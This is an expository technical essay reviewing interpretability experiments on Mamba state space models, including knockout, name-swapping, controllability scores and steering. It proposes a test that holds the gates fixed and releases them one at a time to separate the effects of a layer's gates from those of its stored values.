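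Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also hid a passkey among repeated filler sentences, at eleven depths and three context lengths, and asked an instruction-tuned 2.8-billion-parameter model to retrieve it. The model succeeded, and MambaLRP assigned the highest relevance to the passkey's tokens. A fixed-gate account should handle this kind of question well, because the passkey's content has to travel from its position to the output. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues point out that in more realistic cases a model can give the right answer while relying on irrelevant text.

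### Deleting token weights

Attention knockout is a transformer technique that sets the attention from one position to another to zero and measures how much the prediction worsens. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) applied it to Mamba by setting token weights to zero. They tested 672 facts that every compared model completed correctly, using prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where "Beats Music" is the subject and the rest states the relation. In each run, they zeroed the last token's weights on the subject, the relation, the first token or itself across nine consecutive layers.

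Deleting a token's weight leaves the gates in the first of the nine layers unchanged, because that layer computes its selection values from an unaltered input. Later layers compute theirs from a stream that has already lost some content, so their gates can change. Even in the first layer, the deletion removes only the value that the token contributes. The token's step size still makes older content decay, so a token whose main effect is to erase older content would still do so.

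The convolution also lets some information through, because it copies part of each token into the channel inputs at the next positions. According to Endy and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues had earlier considered it difficult to block individual pairs of tokens for this reason, and instead blocked a token from all later ones. Endy and colleagues did block individual pairs, and found that the results still resembled those for transformers.

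In every model, cutting the last token off from the subject in the later middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer. GPT-2 depended on the relation in the earliest layers, while the Mamba models depended on it only in the later layers.

GPT-2 also depended strongly on the first token, but the Mamba models did not. One of them was Falcon-Mamba, and Nguyen and colleagues had found that token weights in its later layers concentrate on the first token. The two studies used different texts, but together they suggest that a token can have a large weight without having a large effect on the prediction. The channel may carry little at that position, or the output gate may suppress what it carries.

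In Mamba-1, cutting the last token off from itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. Endy and colleagues call this surprising and leave its explanation for future work. The deleted terms may have been lowering the probability of the correct answer, in which case a fixed-gate map would predict the rise. Or the later layers' gates may have responded to inputs unlike those in training. Knockout can't distinguish these explanations, because it lets the gates of the later layers change.

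Endy and colleagues then deleted the weights from subject to last token in only some of the channels, chosen by their learned decay constants. Deleting them in the third of channels that decay most slowly had much the same effect as deleting them in all channels, while deleting them in the third that decay fastest had almost no effect.

The deletion experiment shows that facts travel through channels with a long memory, but part of this result follows from how the channels were sorted. A fast channel has lost most of the subject by the time the last token arrives, so its weights were already close to zero before the deletion. The sorting also ignores the step sizes, which vary with the text and help determine how fast a channel's memory decays.

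### Swapping names in one layer

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso came closer to separating gates from values in their study of mamba-370m. Their prompts introduce three people, then begin a sentence in which two of them give something to the third. The model should complete the sentence with the third person's name.

Several experiments suggest that layer 39 of 48 is a bottleneck. Replacing each layer's input, one position at a time, with the input from a prompt containing a different name changed the answer most at layers 0 and 39. Another experiment looked for the layers that need to move information between tokens. It replaced the input to the convolution in every layer with activations from the altered prompt, then restored one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 39 and 15 were in every set of restored layers, and layer 39 was always restored first. Layer 0 was missing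 from 82% of the sets, so it mostly processes each token separately.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso separately replaced the contributions of layer 39's convolution and found that, at the token after a name, the contribution from one position back carries the name. This is evidence that the convolution moves names one position forward, though they don't know why the model does this. They then took x, the vector that enters the recurrence, at the token after each name and averaged it over 50 to 100 prompts, separately for each name and each place in the prompt. To turn one name into another, they subtracted the old name's average and added the new one's. The model then gave the intended answer more than 95% of the time.

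The simplest conclusion is that layer 39 stores names linearly, as directions that can be added and subtracted. Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but those from the fourth and fifth, where names appear for the second time, were much less so. But the experiment doesn't show that the gates stayed the same, because the layer also computes B, C and Δ from x. The new name may have entered the memory as a new value, under a new B, or with a new step size. A new step size would also change how much of the earlier names survives.

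The edit changes x at one position, after the convolution has run, so it can't affect C at the final token. The output gate bypasses the recurrence and depends only on the stream, which the edit doesn't change. In layer 39, the final token therefore reads the memory with the same C and output gate as before, and only the value, B and Δ at the edited token can have caused the difference.

Another of their experiments held more gates fixed, though it wasn't designed to. They replaced the recurrence's memory at one position with the memory from a prompt with a different name and let the layer continue. Mamba's selection values don't depend on its memory, so the layer kept its original Δ, B and C from that position onwards. In layer 39, replacing the memory affected the answer at positions from the token after the name to the end of the prompt. So the stored content can change the answer even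 when the layer reads it with the original gates.

This supports the fixed-gate account of how layer 39 reads names, but not of how it writes them, because the replacement memory came from a run in which the new name had set its own B and Δ. Later layers also recomputed their gates. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso show the results as heat maps and don't calculate what share of the effect comes from the stored content. They also tried to plot how Δ adds and removes information, but learned little from it.

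Layer 39's output matters almost only at the final token. Removing all of the layer's connections from other positions lowered the pruned circuit's accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%. The layer is a good place for a more careful test because an experimenter only has to explain its output at one position.

### Influence scores from control theory

In control theory, controllability is how far a system's inputs can steer its internal state. Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *X-VMamba*, used it to score image patches in vision models for medical images. They first measured how strongly each patch affects the final state, but the highest scores went to the patches that the layer reads last, because the effects of earlier patches had decayed. They then added up each patch's effects on all later outputs. They call controllability "faithful by construction" because they derive it from the equations of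 the state space model.

In Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, the same researchers applied the score to three Mamba language models, two with 2.8 billion parameters and one with 130 million. For each token, the score adds up

```
‖ C(j) · (decays between k and j) · B(k) ‖      for every later position j
```

This is close to the sum of the absolute token weights that later positions give to token k. The formula comes from differentiating the output with respect to the channel input at k, but the derivative leaves out how that input changes B, C and Δ. It is therefore the derivative of the fixed-gate system and is guaranteed to be faithful only to that system. In the earlier three-token example, where doubling the first input might also double its step size, the formula would understate the effect by a factor of three.

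The algorithm in the language-model paper differs from the fixed-gate system too. It takes the absolute value of every factor before summing over the state modes, so modes that cancel in the real layer add to the score instead. It also uses B without the write factor Δ, so a token that the layer barely writes can score as highly as one it writes strongly.

Mabrok and Zafari report that the score rises with model size and is 6 to 11 times as high in late layers as in early ones. When they added typos and other noise to prompts, the smallest model's average score rose by 6.2% under typos. The average score of a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on filtered text fell by 2 to 7%, depending on the kind of noise. They take this fall as a sign of robustness.

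That conclusion needs more evidence. Each score comes from a separate run with its own gates, and the study doesn't compare changes in the score with changes in the model's predictions. A model could have a lower score on a noisy prompt and still answer it worse. To test the score as a fixed-gate account, one would change a token and check whether its score predicts how much the output changes.

### Steering without separating the routes

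Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) steered Mamba by multiplying selected activations by a constant. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba they chose layer 20, where a measure of how widely the layer spreads information over its parameters spiked sharply.

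Within that layer they looked for activations that depend strongly on the step size, which they call Delta-sensitive. They combined the layer's hidden states using token weights, selected the directions that varied most across a large collection of text, and kept those whose removal hurt the model's predictions. They multiplied the more important ones by 5 and the rest by 2, factors they had tuned on general text. Across seven models and six benchmarks, performance improved by 8.27% on average without tuning for individual tasks.

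The improvement is useful, but it doesn't show that Δ controls the behaviour. An activation can vary across texts because of B, C or the value, so high variance doesn't single out Δ. The method also selected 668 of 768 directions, so it changed most of the layer. Later layers then received a different stream and recomputed their gates. The gain could therefore come from stronger values, different gates in later layers, or both.

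Mohan and colleagues also perturbed these activations on prompts about nine kinds of fact and measured perplexity. They state that it rose by 394.1% in Mamba, but this figure matches only one kind, the original network of a television programme, where perplexity rose from 44.6 to 220.4. Across the nine kinds, the increase ranged from 46% for continents to 475% for capitals. Perplexity changed much less in the transformer they compared. Because the perturbation covers most of a layer's directions, large increases are unsurprising and give little evidence about which part of the recurrence holds the facts.

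### Putting the gates back to their old values

The published design closest to a real test is by Kakati and Puhan, who work on images. They used *MambaLIFT* to divide the difference between an image and a reference among the step size, B and the value, and also checked whether these shares predict the effect of changing the model.

In one VMamba block at a time, the experiment reset a single quantity to its value for the reference image and changed nothing else in the computation. Restoring the reference values of Δ, B and C together while keeping the new content is a fixed-gate run of that block. The experiment then compared the resulting drop in the class score with the share that *MambaLIFT* assigned to that quantity. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the shares and the drops were in the same order.

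| Quantity put back to its reference value | Noise reference | Average-colour reference | Blurred reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ, B and C together | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Only the step size Δ | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Only the write vector | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Only the read vector | −0.16 | −0.22 | −0.04 |
| Value written to memory | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| All of the block's recurrence | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

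The shares for the selection values are almost useless for predicting the effect of removing a factor, and those for the written value are only a little better. Shares and effects agree to within 0.14% for very small changes, so the disagreement comes from the size of the change. When an image replaces noise, Δ, B and the value all change greatly at once, and their joint effects are large. Dividing these joint effects equally among the factors makes the shares add up to the total, but removing one factor removes the whole of every joint effect it is part of.

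Another test shows how large these joint effects are by leaving them out. It repeated the attribution with only the terms in which one of the three write factors changes and the other two stay at their reference values. The shares then added up to −0.7% of the difference in the class score, instead of 100%. The error builds up over the network's 14 blocks, so this figure isn't the error for any single layer. But it suggests that one can't explain the effect of a large input change by adding up the separate effects of the value and each gate.

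Memory produced a similar mismatch. With noise as the reference, *MambaLIFT* attributed 30% of the difference in the class score to memory. But when Kakati and Puhan stopped memory from carrying forward differences from the reference, the class score rose by 29% of that difference, so memory had been lowering the score despite its positive share.

Kakati and Puhan conclude that their decomposition accounts for the difference between two runs but does not estimate what an intervention would do. The same caution applies to fixed-gate shares, which also add up to the output. However, they compare intervention effects only with the shares from their own decomposition and don't report how much of the real change the fixed-gate runs recover. Their models also have one state mode per channel and no output gate, so the results may not carry over to Mamba language models.

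### Releasing one gate at a time

A direct test would measure how much of a real change passes through each route. It needs several runs of the same model:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record the gates of every layer.
2. Replace the output of an early layer with its output on a changed prompt, and let all later layers recompute their gates. The change in the model's answer is the true effect.
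3. Make the same replacement, but give every later layer its recorded gates. Only the values can now carry the change.
4. Repeat step 3 four more times, each time releasing one of B, C, Δ and the output gate and holding the rest.

Each run in steps 3 and 4 recovers some share of the true effect. An invented example shows how to read these shares. One channel with one mode, A = −1, stores a value at token 1 and reads it at token 2, where the channel's input is 0. A change in an earlier layer raises the value from 2 to 3. At token 1, it also raises B from 1 to 1.2 and leaves the step size Δ at 1. At token 2, it raises Δ from 0.1 to 1 and lowers C from 1 to 0.8 and the output gate from 1 to 0.9.

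| What may change | Output | Change from 1.810 | Share of true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.954 | −0.856 | 100% |
| Value only (all gates fixed) | 2.715 | +0.905 | −106% |
| Value and B | 3.257 | +1.448 | −169% |
| Value and C | 2.172 | +0.362 | −42% |
| Value and Δ | 1.104 | −0.706 | 82% |
| Value and output gate | 2.443 | +0.633 | −74% |

The fixed-gate map predicts an increase, but the output falls, mainly because the larger step erases the memory before the channel reads it. Releasing Δ alone recovers most of the effect. The shares don't add up to 100% because the factors multiply, so the reverse test, holding one gate while releasing the others, is also useful. Holding only Δ gives an output of 2.345, a share of −63%, which confirms that the effect depends on Δ.

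None of the experiments described above reports these shares for a Mamba language model. An experimenter could run the test without new theory by computing a layer's selection values from one input and running the recurrence on another with those values.

In Mamba-1, the run needs two copies of x, one from each prompt, to separate the values from the selection values. This is easier in Mamba-2. Δ appears in both the write and the decay, and releasing these separately would show whether a token matters because the layer writes it strongly or because it erases what came before. The fixed runs must also hold the sigmoids and normalisation scales fixed, otherwise some of the gates' effect will look like an effect of the values.

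In a model with many layers, "releasing B" can mean that later layers recompute B from the stream in the current run, which lacks the changes the fixed gates would have made if released. The result then includes how B responds in that run. Alternatively, later layers can use their B from the fully released run, which is the B that belongs to the true effect. A study should state which method it uses. It should also leave out prompts where the true effect is close to zero, because dividing by it makes the shares meaningless.

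Experimenters can first try the test on the simplified one-layer recall circuit, where they can predict the results. Changing the value in a key–value pair should act entirely through x, so the fixed-gate run should recover about 100% of the effect. When the key changes, the run should recover almost nothing until the experimenter releases B, and when the query changes, almost nothing until the experimenter releases C. If the test gave these results, one could trust it more on a model whose mechanism is unknown.

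Layer 39 of mamba-370m would be a natural next case. Swapping names there works more than 95% of the time, and within the layer only the value, B and Δ at one token can be responsible. Repeating the swap with the old B and Δ would show whether changing the value alone is enough. If it were, the layer's fixed-gate map would describe the effect of the old name and also predict the effect of a new one.
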